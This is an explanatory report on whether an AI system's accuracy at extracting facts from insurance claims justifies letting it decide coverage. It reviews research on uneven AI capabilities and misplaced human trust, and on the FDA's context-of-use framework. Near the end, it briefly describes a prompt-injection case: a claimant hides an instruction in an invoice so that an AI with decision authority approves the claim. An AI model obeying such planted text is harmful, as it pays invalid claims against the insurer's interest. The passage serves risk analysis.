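# Whether AI success in one stage of a workflow justifies extending it to other stages

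## The decision and the terms it needs

Scope expansion means giving an AI system a part of a process, or a degree of authority within a part, that it did not have before. Organisations usually bring in an AI system for one job, such as reading incoming forms. When that job goes well, someone proposes giving the system the next one, with the first success as the main argument. Whether that argument holds depends on what the first success is evidence of.

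Some industries are under strong pressure to extend AI to more stages of their workflows. BCG's *How AI Agents Cut Costs for Health Insurers* (2026) describes insurers moving from asking how to automate more steps to asking how to automate "entire functions and processes". BCG is a consultancy with a commercial interest in the matter.

### Workflow, stage, record and transfer

A workflow is a sequence of stages in which later work relies on the output of earlier work. A stage is a part of a workflow with its own input, output and standard of success. *Work Agents* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI systems that carry out office and professional tasks, divides workflows in much the same way, with each stage producing an output, a decision or a confirmation on which another stage or participant relies. In its example, even a correct financial forecast cannot take effect without a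 required approval.

In this report, a stage is a part of a workflow whose output someone else relies on. Phases that a system creates for its own convenience don't count. For example, Anthropic's Research product first searches and then attaches citations, but the user wants a sourced answer and would be just as well served by any other arrangement that produced an equally good one. The distinction matters in practice because a stage that someone else relies on needs its own standard of success, and only work with its own standard can have its own error rate.

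The existing record is the system's results in the stage it already performs. Transfer is the extent to which results in one stage are evidence about results in another. It depends on which two stages are involved, so a system cannot have "good transfer" in general. *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose* (Reynolds, 2026) similarly argues that one benchmark score can give substantial support to a prediction about further questions built from the same template, but very little to a prediction about open-ended professional work.

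A longer record does not settle the matter either. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026), whose main case is automated driving, argues that an evaluation's validity depends on both how much data there is and whether someone designed the measurement to support the claim.

### An insurer's claims process

The insurer in this example and its figures are invented. Its claims workflow has five stages. Staff first sort incoming claims by type and urgency. An AI system then extracts the facts from the documents (date of loss, stated cause, items damaged and sums claimed) and enters them on a form. A claims handler reads the form alongside the policy and decides whether the policy covers the loss. Other staff then set the payment amount and write to the customer.

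Checkers compared the system's forms with the underlying documents for 5,000 claims, before anyone had corrected the forms, and found an error in 60 of them, or 1.2%. The head of claims is pleased with this result and proposes that the system decide coverage too.

The extraction stage resembles existing systems. *Leveraging LLMs for Unstructured Claims Data Analysis* (2026) describes one where a large language model (LLM) draws values from medical records and adjusters' reports, attaches a confidence score and a snippet of source text to each, and flags low-confidence values for manual review. An error rate measured after such a review would reflect the performance of both the system and the reviewers, so it matters that the invented insurer counted errors before correction.

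### What "it worked" runs together

The head of claims says that the system worked, which could mean that it extracts facts well, that it would decide coverage well, or that extraction and the coverage decision would work one after the other with no person between them. The 5,000 checks directly test only extraction.

Suppose a customer of the invented insurer reports water damage to a kitchen floor. The system correctly records the date, the plumber's finding of a worn seal and the cost of the repair. The policy covers a sudden escape of water but not gradual leaks. Whether a worn seal that finally gave way one night counts as sudden depends on the policy wording and the cause of the loss, and can't be determined from the entries on the form. The checkers would mark this form as correct even if the system went on to refuse a claim it should have paid. The error rate would be 1.2% however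 the system decided coverage, so it doesn't measure how well the system makes those decisions.

Careful document reading may still be an indirect sign that a system will be better at coverage, since a handler working from wrong facts will decide badly. But the closeness of two steps in a workflow is a poor guide to whether AI will be similarly good at both. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026), an economic model of how firms divide work between people and AI, treats AI's capabilities as "broad but jagged", varying sharply even between adjacent steps.

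Insurance is a fairly direct example. *InsClaimBench* (2026), a benchmark by researchers at Fudan and Nanjing universities, scored six LLMs on 3,780 claim files at several levels. At the lowest level, the model answers true-or-false questions about single rules, such as whether the customer disclosed information truthfully. Above that, it decides whether the claim is payable, and then how much to pay. Four claims experts did the same work on a sample of about a tenth of the case families.

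| | Single rules correct | Payout decision correct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Sol (best of the six on rules) | 95.48% | 80.05% |
| Claims experts (sample) | 93.99% | 96.79% |

The model scored slightly higher than the experts on single rules but almost 17 percentage points lower on the decision to pay. Its score fell to 69.72% when both the decision and the amount had to be right. An insurer that had compared the model with its own staff only on rules could reasonably have concluded that it was ready to make the decision.

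The comparison has limits. An LLM generated the claim files, which lack the gaps and contradictions of real paperwork, and the experts saw only part of the set. The benchmark also did not test extraction itself. But judging a rule is closer to making a coverage decision than copying a date is, so the gap does not support inferring success at coverage decisions from success at extraction.

The claim about joining the stages needs its own evidence, even if the system proves good at both. Reynolds states the general principle that support for one inference and support for the next do not add up to support for the two in sequence. In his hypothetical example from legal research, a model answers 90% of legal questions correctly when given the relevant text. Separately, lawyers catch 99% of the fabricated citations in drafts from an application that searches a legal database. These findings can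 both be true while the application omits a controlling case on 20% of requests. If the lawyers are not told to search for missing cases, a fifth of the finished memos contain a serious defect. Neither finding reveals this problem, because the model was tested without searching and the study of the lawyers counted only fabrications.

Something similar can happen at the invented insurer. At present the handler works between extraction and the later stages, and occasionally notices that the date on the form doesn't match the plumber's invoice. If the system decides coverage from its own forms, nobody will be there to catch the mismatch. At an error rate of 1.2%, about 120 of every 10,000 claims would reach the coverage stage with a faulty form. Neither the extraction checks nor a test of coverage that used only correct forms would show how many of those faults would turn a right decision into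 a wrong one.

Demirer and colleagues call work manual when a person does it without AI, augmented when a person checks the AI's output, and automated when that output passes straight into the next AI step. The proposal would move extraction from augmented to automated, and much of the expected saving comes from removing the human check. The head of claims thinks of the proposal as being about coverage and may not have noticed that it also changes extraction.

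### A new task, or more authority in the same one

An AI system's scope can expand in two ways. The system can take on a different task, as when it goes from extracting facts to judging coverage, or it can gain authority within a task, as when it starts making coverage decisions it previously only suggested. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) separates the question of which functions to automate from the question of how far to automate them. A paper hosted by STS Roundtable lists the model's four kinds of function as acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Extracting facts is mostly acquiring information, and deciding coverage is choosing an action.

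Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) argue in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* that a developer can deliberately choose how much autonomy an agent has, separately from how capable it is. They define five levels by the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* (2026), a survey of AI in the running of computer services, ranks systems by the strongest action they take without a new human decision. A diagnostic tool that learns to choose its own queries becomes more capable, but it still cannot change anything in the service it inspects.

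This gives the insurer options between yes and no. The system could draft a coverage opinion for the handler to read before deciding, which would be a new task with very little authority. It could enter a decision that takes effect only when a handler approves it. Or it could decide alone, and a handler could review the results afterwards. The proposal to "let it decide coverage" would give the system the new task and full authority at once. Each option also needs different evidence. The insurer needs to know how good the handler's decisions are with the draft available if the system only drafts opinions, and how good the system's own decisions are if it decides alone.

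An AI system's authority can also grow without anyone proposing it. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reports on a study by Anthropic of its coding agent's users. Experienced users tended to stop approving each action and let the agent run automatically, but they also interrupted it more often when something looked wrong. They seem to have replaced one kind of oversight with another, whereas staff at an insurer may stop checking each action and never start interrupting. The law firm McGuireWoods asks whether trained professionals at insurers really review AI recommendations before a claim decision becomes final, or whether the technology is in effect deciding. If a handler approves every suggestion without opening the file, the system has the authority regardless of the written procedure, and the insurer has expanded the system's scope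 without deciding to.

### Two ways of getting it wrong

The insurer can extend the system too early, to a stage it does badly, or refuse an extension that would have worked. Parasuraman and Riley, writing about people who operate automated equipment, called overreliance on automation "misuse" and neglect of automation that would have helped "disuse".

Extending AI too early means refusing valid claims and paying invalid ones. Customers go without money they are owed, some appeal, and the insurer has to reopen files, correct payments and explain itself to a regulator. An AI system also repeats a mistake across every similar claim until someone finds it, whereas a handler who misreads an exclusion affects only their own files.

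Australia's Robodebt scheme shows how much harm extending automation to another stage can do. For years the Department of Human Services had matched welfare records against tax data and used the discrepancies to choose about 20,000 files a year for compliance officers to examine. Under Robodebt, discrepancies led to debts automatically. As Information Age's *Crude and cruel shameful Robodebt findings laid bare* explains, the scheme divided a person's yearly income by 26 and raised a debt where that figure differed from what the person had reported for the fortnight. Someone who earned A$26,000 in the first half of a year and nothing in the second would appear to have earned A$1,000 every fortnight, so a truthful report of no income would look false. About 526,000 people received debt notices. According to APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commision Overview of Final Report* (2024), the inquiry found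 that the scheme produced inaccurate results and did not comply with the Social Security Act, and the government reduced all debts based on averaging to zero.

Like the insurer's proposal, Robodebt changed what an output was used for. A discrepancy that had been a reason for an officer to look at a file became sufficient grounds for a debt. Robodebt is no guide to how often an AI system would err, because it used simple arithmetic and essentially no AI, and it was unlawful as well as inaccurate.

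A mistaken refusal is harder to see. Customers wait longer for decisions, handlers spend their days on claims the system could have settled, and people keep making errors the system would have avoided. Nobody sends out notices about any of this, and an inquiry is unlikely, so refusing the change wrongly seems harmless to the person who has to approve it.

A little arithmetic shows how the two costs bear on the decision. Let p be the probability that the system would meet the insurer's standard for coverage decisions, E the loss from extending if it would not, and R the loss from refusing if it would. Extending has an expected loss of (1 − p) × E and refusing has one of p × R, so extending is the better choice only when

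p > E / (E + R).

If the invented insurer thinks a premature extension would cost nine times as much as a mistaken refusal, p has to exceed 0.9 to justify extending. The threshold is lower when mistakes are less expensive and reversible, and giving the system less authority is one way to make them less expensive. The 98.8% of extraction forms without an error is not an estimate of p, though it is easily mistaken for one. The insurer can also delay the decision and spend some time and money finding out more about p.

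Doing so takes several steps, and their order matters. The insurer first needs to understand why a 1.2% error rate makes the coverage decision look safer than anyone has shown it to be. It then writes down what the system would do and uses that statement to compare extraction with coverage in detail. It also looks at how well success at one stage has predicted success at another elsewhere. From this, it can judge how much weight to give the 5,000 checks. The remaining evidence has to come from testing, first on coverage alone and then on extraction and coverage together. If the results are good enough, the insurer extends the system's scope one step at a time and keeps the ability to take coverage back from it.

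## Why a good record makes an untested stage look safe

If a new claims handler at the hypothetical insurer had filled in 5,000 forms with only 60 mistakes, the head of claims would have some reason to try her on coverage decisions. A person who reads documents that carefully has usually understood them too. Managers often judge staff this way, and it is natural to judge an AI system the same way.

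Success at one task is weaker evidence of success at a related task for an AI than for a person. Models often pass one test of a concept and fail another that anyone who understood the concept would find easy. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026), a paper on using LLMs in place of people in experiments, gives the example of a model that can define metaphor. Most people would expect it to recognise metaphors in a text as well, but it may not.

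In a laboratory experiment reported in *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025), subjects predicted what GPT-4o would choose in a set of problems when acting for a human user. On average, their predictions were much closer to other people's choices than to GPT-4o's. The experiment was about choices rather than accuracy, but it suggests that people fill gaps in their knowledge of an AI system with what they know about people.

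### What people infer from one answer

In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) measured how seeing a model's answer to one question affects a person's belief that it will answer a different question correctly. They call this relationship the "human generalization function".

In the online survey, respondents first estimated how likely an LLM was to answer a question correctly. They then saw how an LLM had answered another question and could revise their estimate. The survey didn't name any model, so respondents couldn't rely on a product's reputation. The questions came from 79 tasks in two widely used benchmarks, ranging from school mathematics and law to puzzles chosen because they are hard for LLMs.

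In a pilot with randomly paired questions, most pairs produced no change in belief. People evidently don't assume that a model that succeeds at one thing will succeed at everything. To collect more cases where beliefs did change, the researchers ran the survey in stages. After each stage they trained BERT, a small language model, to predict which pairs would change people's minds, and then favoured those pairs in the next stage. The share of the resulting 18,972 examples that show a change is therefore not an estimate of how often people generalise in ordinary life.

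People generalise from one question to another when the two seem related. At the invented insurer, extraction and coverage involve the same customer, documents and form, so the head of claims probably sees them as very closely related.

Respondents' inferences were sometimes badly wrong. Vafa and colleagues list cases in which people saw Llama-2 (70B), a model from Meta, answer one question correctly, became more confident about another, and were mistaken:

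- It worked out an economic quantity correctly but got a line of basic arithmetic wrong.
- It correctly tracked one football player through a series of position changes, then failed on an almost identical problem about another player.
- It knew what Hume thought morality was based on, but could not say which was clearly wrong: stabbing someone, or taking away a son's games because he had skipped school.

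### When a better model gives worse results

These mistaken beliefs matter because they affect what people use a model for. An ordinary benchmark scores a model on a fixed set of questions. Vafa and colleagues define human-deployed performance as the model's accuracy on the questions that people choose to give it:

human-deployed performance = Σ h(x | f) × t(x, f(x)).

Here h(x | f) is the share of use that people give to question x when they have model f, and t is 1 if the model's answer is correct and 0 if it isn't. A better model gets more answers right, so t is 1 for more questions. But it can also change h by leading people to ask it questions it can't answer.

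Their example compares two models. The first answers every arithmetic question correctly and no others. The second does equally well at arithmetic and also answers every multivariable calculus question correctly, but fails at single-variable calculus. The second model is therefore at least as good on every question. A user who tries the first model soon learns that it can only do arithmetic and uses it only for that, while a user who sees the second succeed at arithmetic and advanced calculus may conclude that it can do all mathematics.

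Suppose each user has 100 questions of each kind. The first model receives 100 questions and gets all of them right. The second receives 300 and gets 200 right, so its accuracy is 67%. But it has also produced 100 more correct answers than the first, so whether its user is worse off depends on how much harm the 100 wrong answers do. They do little harm to a student with an answer key, but an insurer that wrongly refuses 100 claims has a serious problem.

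Vafa and colleagues then compared eight LLMs on how well people's beliefs about them matched what they could do. For each question they calculated

y × b + α × (1 − y) × (1 − b),

where b is the person's belief that the model will be right, y is 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, and α is the weight on wrong answers. They then scaled the totals to run from 0 to 1. A person with these priorities should use the model only when b is at least α / (1 + α). If α is 9 this comes to 90%, the same threshold as in the invented insurer's decision. The scores for three of the models were as follows.

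| Belief needed before using the model | Alpaca (7B) | Llama-2 (70B) | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.466 | 0.512 | 0.569 |
| 90% | 0.397 | 0.393 | 0.408 |
| 95% | 0.393 | 0.384 | 0.386 |
| 99% | 0.392 | 0.381 | 0.379 |

GPT-4, the most capable of the eight, had the best score when errors carried a small penalty and the worst when the penalty was largest. The researchers conclude that larger models can give people false confidence, but the differences behind this conclusion are small. GPT-4 still had the best score at 90%, and at 99% it trailed Alpaca, a much weaker model, by only 0.013. This part of the study also used BERT's predictions of people's beliefs rather than respondents' answers.

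At the 99% threshold, the score depends almost entirely on how much people trust the model on questions it gets wrong. Scores of about 0.38 imply that people would have given each model roughly a 60% chance of being right on those questions. All eight models have this problem, and the evidence for that is stronger than the evidence that the best model has it worst.

All eight models date from 2023 or earlier, so the scores in the table do not describe current models, which would pass many of the questions the older ones failed. Current models are still uneven, as the gap between their scores on single rules and on payout decisions in InsClaimBench illustrates.

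### Confidence carried from one task to the next

*Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) tests a similar idea to the earlier survey's, over repeated use. It avoids the problem of ageing models by using a scripted AI. In the experiment, 240 people worked with this simulated assistant on three tasks in random order. The assistant was right 30% of the time at finding grammar errors, 60% at planning a day's travel and 90% at answering questions about pictures.

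Participants did ten items of each task. For each item, they chose whether to answer themselves or let the AI answer, then saw the correct answer and estimated the AI's chance of being right next time. Participants who finished one task 10 points more confident in the AI began the next 3 to 4 points more confident, before seeing it do any of the new work. The AI's actual accuracy on the earlier task did not help predict this starting confidence once the researchers controlled for participants' confidence at the end of that task.

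Biswas and colleagues count any such carry-over as irrational, because the tasks were unrelated and a rational person would start afresh. This standard is demanding, since someone who knows little else about a system can reasonably treat success at one task as weak evidence of its general quality. But an insurer deciding on coverage needs to know how strong that evidence is, and the participants could not have known this.

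The carried-over belief also affected behavior, as participants with more confidence in the AI were more likely to let it answer. Participants corrected their beliefs as results came in, but only about half as far as Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, requires. If staff at the invented insurer behaved similarly, their excess confidence about coverage would shrink as mistakes came to light, but those mistakes would harm customers in the meantime.

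*Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) reports that participants expected an AI's different abilities to be highly correlated, even after seeing evidence that they weren't.

### Consultants on both sides of the frontier

The studies so far mostly used short questions with clear answers. Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues tested realistic professional work in *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (*Organization Science*, 2026). In their 2023 experiment, 758 BCG consultants worked either without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and an overview of how to write prompts for it.

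About half the consultants developed a new shoe for a neglected market through 18 tasks, such as proposing ideas, dividing the market into segments and drafting a press release. The researchers had checked beforehand that GPT-4 could do this work well. Consultants with AI completed 12.2% more tasks, worked 25.1% faster and produced answers that graders scored about 30% higher.

The other consultants had to recommend which of a company's brands had the most potential for growth. They had a spreadsheet that seemed complete and notes from interviews with company insiders. The notes contained details that changed the right answer, and GPT-4 tended to miss them. The results were:

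| | Correct recommendation |
|---|---|
| Without AI | 84.5% |
| With GPT-4 | 70.6% |
| With GPT-4 and the prompting overview | 60% |

The drop averaged 19 percentage points across the two AI groups. The researchers had designed the two sets of work to be comparably complex, and both resembled consultants' daily work. The consultants had no indication from the brand question that the AI would be less useful for it.

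The problem didn't show in the recommendations either. Graders who did not know the correct answer scored each one for clarity and coherence on a scale from 1 to 10. Even among consultants who chose the wrong brand, those with AI scored more than a point higher than those without. A manager at the invented insurer who judged the system's coverage decisions by reading some of its draft explanations could be misled in the same way. An explanation for refusing the worn-seal claim might set out the policy wording clearly and still reach the wrong conclusion.

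The experiment did not test whether success with AI makes people overconfident, though it is often cited as evidence that it does. Different people did the two kinds of work, so nobody went from a task where GPT-4 had helped them to one where it misled them. Dell'Acqua and colleagues also used only one task beyond GPT-4's abilities, and they chose it because the model struggled with it, so the 19-point drop does not estimate what happens on a typical new task. The finding that applies to the insurer is that experienced professionals could not reliably tell where the AI would fail, even in their own field.

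### Trust in a part and trust in the whole

Ideally, the head of claims would trust the system's extraction and reserve judgement about its coverage decisions. *Trust in Automation* (2004), John Lee and Katrina See's review of research on how people rely on machines, calls this kind of separation functional specificity. People with high functional specificity trust each function of a system according to how well it works, while those with low functional specificity have a single level of trust for the whole system.

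Functional specificity differs from calibration, which is how well trust matches what the automation can do. The head of claims could be perfectly calibrated about extraction, expecting an error in about 1.2% of forms, and still wrongly apply the same confidence to coverage.

*System-Wide Versus Component-Specific Trust Using Multiple Aids* (Keller and Rice, 2010) tested whether people separate their trust in this way. Participants performed a simulated flight task while monitoring several gauges with the help of automated aids. Some aids made mistakes and others were perfectly reliable, but participants treated the perfect aids much as they treated the unreliable ones.

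In that experiment, bad aids reduced trust in a good one. The insurer faces the opposite risk, that a good component will raise trust in an untested one. Still, if people form a single judgement of a system whose parts differ, that judgement will be too low for the best part and too high for the worst. The aids in the flight task also did similar jobs, so it is easier to see why people would judge them together. Reading a form and interpreting an exclusion are different jobs, but the insurer would get both from one product with one name.

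The way people talk about AI probably encourages this. *Beliefs and Misconceptions around Integrated Conversational AI* (2026) notes a tendency to make binary judgements about whether an LLM can do something. "It can handle claims" is one such judgement, and it doesn't allow for a system that can handle only some parts of a claim.

### When one failure counts against everything

People also generalise too far from failure. *Algorithmic Transference* (Longoni, Cian and Kyung, 2023) reported 13 studies of how people respond to mistakes by AI systems in government. Participants who learned that one algorithm had failed became more doubtful about another algorithm. They generalised less when a person had made the mistake. The researchers attributed the difference to a belief that AI systems are more alike than people are.

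Biswas and colleagues describe a similar result by Richardson and colleagues, in which poor performance by one algorithm made people less willing to use unrelated ones. The survey by Vafa and colleagues also suggests that people generalize more from failures than from successes. Their model predicted a change of belief 46% of the time after a wrong answer and 32% of the time after a right one. A correct answer to an easy question often had little effect on people's beliefs about a hard one, while a wrong answer made them less confident about both.

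Losing trust in an AI after a strange mistake can be as unfounded as overconfidence. *Human Learning about AI* (Dreyfuss and Raux, 2024) studied users of an AI that gave parenting advice. Among equally uninformative answers, those that didn't resemble what a person might have said reduced trust and future use significantly more than those that did. People seem to read a strange mistake as a sign of general incompetence, because a person who made it would probably be incompetent.

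However, the evidence on strange mistakes is mixed. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, showed 577 people ten attempts by an AI tool to draw diagrams. Participants saw one, three or five failures, either on the simplest diagrams or on the most complex. They then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, with a reward of $0.50 for each success. Average bids were $0.27 after one failure, $0.24 after three and $0.21 after five. The researchers expected failures on simple diagrams to lower bids more, but the difference was about a cent and not statistically significant.

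The bids also fell surprisingly little as failures increased. Someone who expected to do as well as the demonstrations would break even by bidding $0.45 after seeing one failure in ten and $0.25 after seeing five. That is a drop of 20 cents, but actual bids dropped by 6 cents. The break-even figures are only a rough guide, because participants had to write their own instructions for the tool. The people in this experiment seem to have underreacted to failure, whereas those studied by Longoni and her co-authors overreacted. One possible reason is that the bidders saw successes alongside the failures, while someone who hears about a government scandal usually hears only about the failure.

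At the invented insurer, a badly publicised coverage error could lead managers to withdraw the system from extraction too, even though it would be working as well there as before. This would be disuse in Parasuraman and Riley's sense. Until something like that happens, the head of claims sees only rare, small errors in extraction, and the system has had no opportunity to make a visible mistake about coverage.

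### Safeguards for the person deciding

The evidence for training in AI as a remedy is discouraging. The consultants who received the prompting overview did worse on the brand question than those who had GPT-4 alone, although the difference was only marginally significant. Biswas and colleagues found that people with higher AI literacy started each task with more optimistic beliefs about the AI. Training that deals specifically with where a system fails may still help, but neither study tested it.

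**Separate scores for each stage.** The insurer can stop reporting a single figure for "the system" and report each claim about it separately. For the invented insurer, the report would look like this:

| What the insurer wants to know | Claims checked | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Does the system extract facts correctly? | 5,000 | 1.2% |
| Does it decide coverage correctly? | 0 | Unknown |
| Do extraction and coverage work in sequence? | 0 | Unknown |

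Biswas and colleagues similarly recommend reliability indicators for each kind of task, but they did not test whether these work. They may not, since participants in *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* still expected an AI's abilities to be correlated after seeing that they were not. Separate scores are more likely to help if the insurer builds them into its rules. A rule that nobody may approve a stage with an unknown error rate doesn't depend on the approver's intuitions being sound, and it is stronger if the insurer sets the required result before testing.

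Anthis and colleagues randomly assigned people to see more or fewer failures, and found that seeing failures lowers reliance. The 60 faulty forms are extraction failures, so showing them would make the head of claims more cautious about coverage without showing how well the system decides it. Cases like the worn seal, where every entry on the form is correct but the decision could still be wrong, would be more useful. The insurer should show these cases together with the number tested and the number the system got right, because a few memorable mistakes on their own could produce the overreaction that Longoni and her co-authors found.

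**A decision-maker who did not run the first project may find it easier to say no to expanding it.** The head of claims chose the extraction system, has taken credit for its results and would look good if it expanded. The best-known evidence comes from Barry Staw's *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy* (1976), in which business students divided research money between two divisions of a company. Students who learned that their own earlier choice had gone badly put more money into the same division than students who had inherited the bad choice. When the earlier choice had gone well, the amount depended little on who had made it.

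Staw's result gives only weak support for changing the decision-maker now, because the invented insurer's first project has gone well. It gives more support for doing so later, if a trial of coverage decisions goes badly and the head of claims wants to continue. An outsider can also wrongly infer from success at extraction that the system will succeed at coverage. Many survey respondents in the study by Vafa and colleagues expected success where the model failed, even though they had no stake in any model. An independent decision-maker told only that the system is 98.8% accurate is in much the same position, and would need the separate scores as much as the head of claims does.

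## Comparing the tested stage with the proposed one

To find out how relevant the system's extraction record is to coverage, the hypothetical insurer can write down exactly what the system does now and what it would do under the proposal, then compare the two. This needs no test data and usually raises questions that the proposal left open.

### Writing a context of use

A context of use is a written statement of what a system does, on which inputs, for which decision and with what human checking. The US Food and Drug Administration uses the term in a draft guidance, *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025), which proposes how to judge evidence that drug companies produce with AI. The guidance defines it as the "specific role and scope" of a model in answering a question. The company first states the question, then says what the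 model will do and whether other evidence will help answer it.

In one of the FDA's hypothetical examples, Drug A can cause a life-threatening reaction. In earlier trials, every participant stayed under inpatient monitoring for 24 hours after dosing. The company now wants a model to predict each participant's risk from lab results and other baseline data, so that low-risk participants can go home. The model's role is to sort participants into high and low risk, and its scope is that its prediction alone determines who goes home. Saying that the model "predicts reactions" would be true but would leave out the scope, which makes a mistake dangerous.

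For extraction, the invented insurer's statement could read:

The system reads the documents sent with a claim and fills in a form with the date of loss, stated cause, items damaged and sums claimed. A claims handler reads the form alongside the policy and decides whether the policy covers the loss.

For coverage, it could read:

The system reads the completed form and the customer's policy and decides whether the policy covers the loss. Staff then set the payment or write to refuse the claim. Nobody reviews the decision before it takes effect.

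The head of claims proposed only that the system "decide coverage". Whoever writes the second statement therefore has to settle whether the system will receive the original documents or only its own form, whether it will handle every policy the insurer has sold, including old wordings, and whether it can pass uncertain claims to a handler. These details change what the insurer needs to test. A system that receives only the form can't detect that the plumber's invoice contradicts it. A system that can pass on difficult claims will probably make fewer mistakes on the rest, but the insurer then needs to know how many it passes on.

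The 5,000 checks cover only the kinds of claims and documents that arrived while the checkers were at work. If customers have since started sending photographs of handwritten receipts, the 1.2% error rate is already slightly out of date, even for extraction.

### The comparison

With both statements written, the insurer can compare the stages on seven features. The entries below are for the invented insurer.

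| | Fact extraction | Coverage decision |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Claim documents | The system's own form and the policy |
| Output | Dates, causes, items and sums | Covered or not covered |
| Standard of success | The form matches the documents | The decision is right under the policy and the law |
| Cost and reversibility of errors | Usually small, and easy to correct before the decision | A valid claim refused or an invalid one paid; hard to reverse unless someone complains |
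| Time before an error shows | Often the same day | Weeks or months, or never |
| Who checks | A handler reads every form | Nobody before the decision takes effect |
| Tools and permissions | Open documents, fill in a form | Open policy records, enter a decision that leads to payment or refusal |

Differences in inputs, output and standard of success make the extraction error rate less useful for predicting the coverage error rate. The other four features mostly affect how accurate the system needs to be and how soon anyone would notice if it weren't accurate enough.

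The main new input is the policy, which the extraction checks never involved. In a policy, unlike an invoice, a definition on one page can change the meaning of an exclusion on another, and a later amendment can override both. The form, which is the system's own earlier output, would also be a new input. The FDA warns that a model may perform worse in use if the data there differ from the data used to develop it, so it asks companies to explain how their test data apply to the context of use.

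The two stages produce different kinds of output. When the system extracts a date, the right answer is somewhere in the documents, but a case like the worn seal requires judgement.

Error rates for the two outputs can't be compared directly either. A form has several entries, each with many possible values, so a system that guessed would almost never fill one in correctly. A coverage decision has only two possible values. If 85% of the invented insurer's claims are valid, a system that approved every claim without reading the policies would have an error rate of only 15%, even though it would approve every invalid claim.

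Checkers can settle a disagreement about a date by looking at the document. For coverage, the insurer needs a reference standard, which is the answer or judgement it scores the system's output against. That standard would probably come from experienced handlers, who sometimes disagree. The FDA asks companies to describe how they produced their reference answers and how well that method performs. Even the claims experts in InsClaimBench differed from the benchmark's answer on about one payout decision in 31. If an insurer used its 1.2% figure from extraction as the target for coverage, it could be asking for more agreement than its own handlers can reach.

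A handler who notices a faulty form loses a few minutes. A wrong coverage decision can cost a customer the price of a new kitchen, and it goes uncorrected unless the customer appeals. The insurer therefore needs more confidence before extending AI to coverage. If extending AI wrongly and holding back wrongly were equally harmful, the insurer would need only a better than even chance of success, compared with the 90% it requires for coverage. If that was roughly the situation when the insurer introduced AI for extraction, evidence that was good enough then would not be good enough for coverage, even if it had been about coverage.

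Slow feedback makes early results look better than they are. A customer whose valid claim the system refuses may take months to complain, and a customer who receives money in error has little reason to complain. Few complaints in the first three months would therefore be very weak evidence that the system works. The errors found through complaints would also be mostly wrong refusals, so a system that paid almost every claim could seem excellent for years.

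Because handlers check the system's work, a lack of customer complaints since the system arrived would reflect the performance of both, whereas the 1.2% error rate reflects the system alone. The lack of complaints would stop being relevant once the handlers were gone. The FDA makes a similar distinction when it asks companies to evaluate the "human-AI team" wherever a person works with the model.

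New permissions would let the system fail in new ways. With access to policy records, it could open the wrong customer's policy or an expired version of the right one. A dishonest claimant could also hide an instruction in an invoice to approve the claim, an attack known as prompt injection. During extraction, the hidden text could at worst spoil a form that a handler then reads, but once the system has authority to decide claims, it could lead to a payment. The 5,000 checks contain no failures of this kind because the system did not have the permissions that make them possible.

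A single difference can make the proposed stage unsuitable, so counting differences would be a poor way to decide. The proposed stage could match the existing one on six features and still be unsuitable because nobody can say what a correct output is. The numerical weight to give the existing stage's record is a separate calculation, which also depends on how much performance has differed between stages elsewhere.

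The comparison can also favour an extension. If the system rereads the original documents when it decides coverage, its extraction record directly supports using it for that reading. Sorting incoming claims by type and urgency, which the insurer's staff still do, may be a better candidate than coverage. It uses the same documents as extraction, and a person can usually check the result by reading them. A handler who opens a claim of the wrong type will notice. Urgency needs more care, because a family with no roof could wait for days behind routine claims if the system misjudges it. Even so, sorting resembles extraction more than coverage does, although coverage comes next in the workflow.

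### How much evidence a use requires

The FDA's draft also ties how demanding the tests should be to the risk of using the model. That risk depends on model influence, which is how much the model's output counts relative to other evidence, and decision consequence, which is how serious a wrong decision would be. As the risk rises, the company sets stricter acceptance criteria and gives the FDA more detail.

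For Drug A, both factors are high. The model's output alone determines who goes home, and someone wrongly sent home could have a life-threatening reaction without proper treatment. The FDA's other example is Drug B, an injectable medicine sold in multi-dose vials. An AI system checks images of every vial for the right volume. The consequence of a mistake is again high, because a wrong volume can lead to medication errors. But the manufacturer also measures the volume in a sample from each batch before releasing the batch, so the FDA rates the model's influence as low and the overall risk as medium.

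A company rates the model's influence on a decision separately from the consequence of a wrong decision, which stays the same however the company uses the model. For the hypothetical insurer, refusing a valid claim does as much harm when a handler decides with the help of a draft as when the system decides alone. Limiting the system to drafts reduces its influence only if the handler actually examines the file.

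If the insurer let the system decide alone and reviewed one decision in 20 afterwards, that review would protect customers much less than the sampling of Drug B does. Vials in a batch normally come from the same production process, so the manufacturer can learn a good deal about the rest from a sample, which it takes before anyone receives the drug. Claims vary more, and the other 19 decisions would take effect without review. The insurer should therefore treat the system's influence on those 19 as high and not expect the same reduction.

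A model that falls short doesn't necessarily end the proposal. The FDA lists several possible responses:

- bring in other evidence, so that the decision depends less on the model
- test more rigorously, or add data for developing the model
- add controls that reduce the risk
- change the modelling approach
- revise or reject the context of use.

If the system's coverage decisions turned out to be good but not good enough, the insurer could change "decides" to "drafts an opinion" in its statement and ask whether the evidence supports the revised statement.

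The framework has limits as a model for an insurer. It gives no numerical thresholds, and the FDA says that rating the risk takes expertise and judgement, so two careful people could rate the same use differently. It also covers only evidence about the safety, effectiveness or quality of drugs, and excludes internal office work that doesn't affect these. The recommendations aren't binding, and Drug Discovery News still listed the guidance as a draft in mid-2026. The idea of a stated use has wider support, however. EIN Presswire's *Guiding Principles of Good AI Practice in Drug Development* includes a "clear context of use" among ten principles that the FDA developed with the European Medicines Agency.

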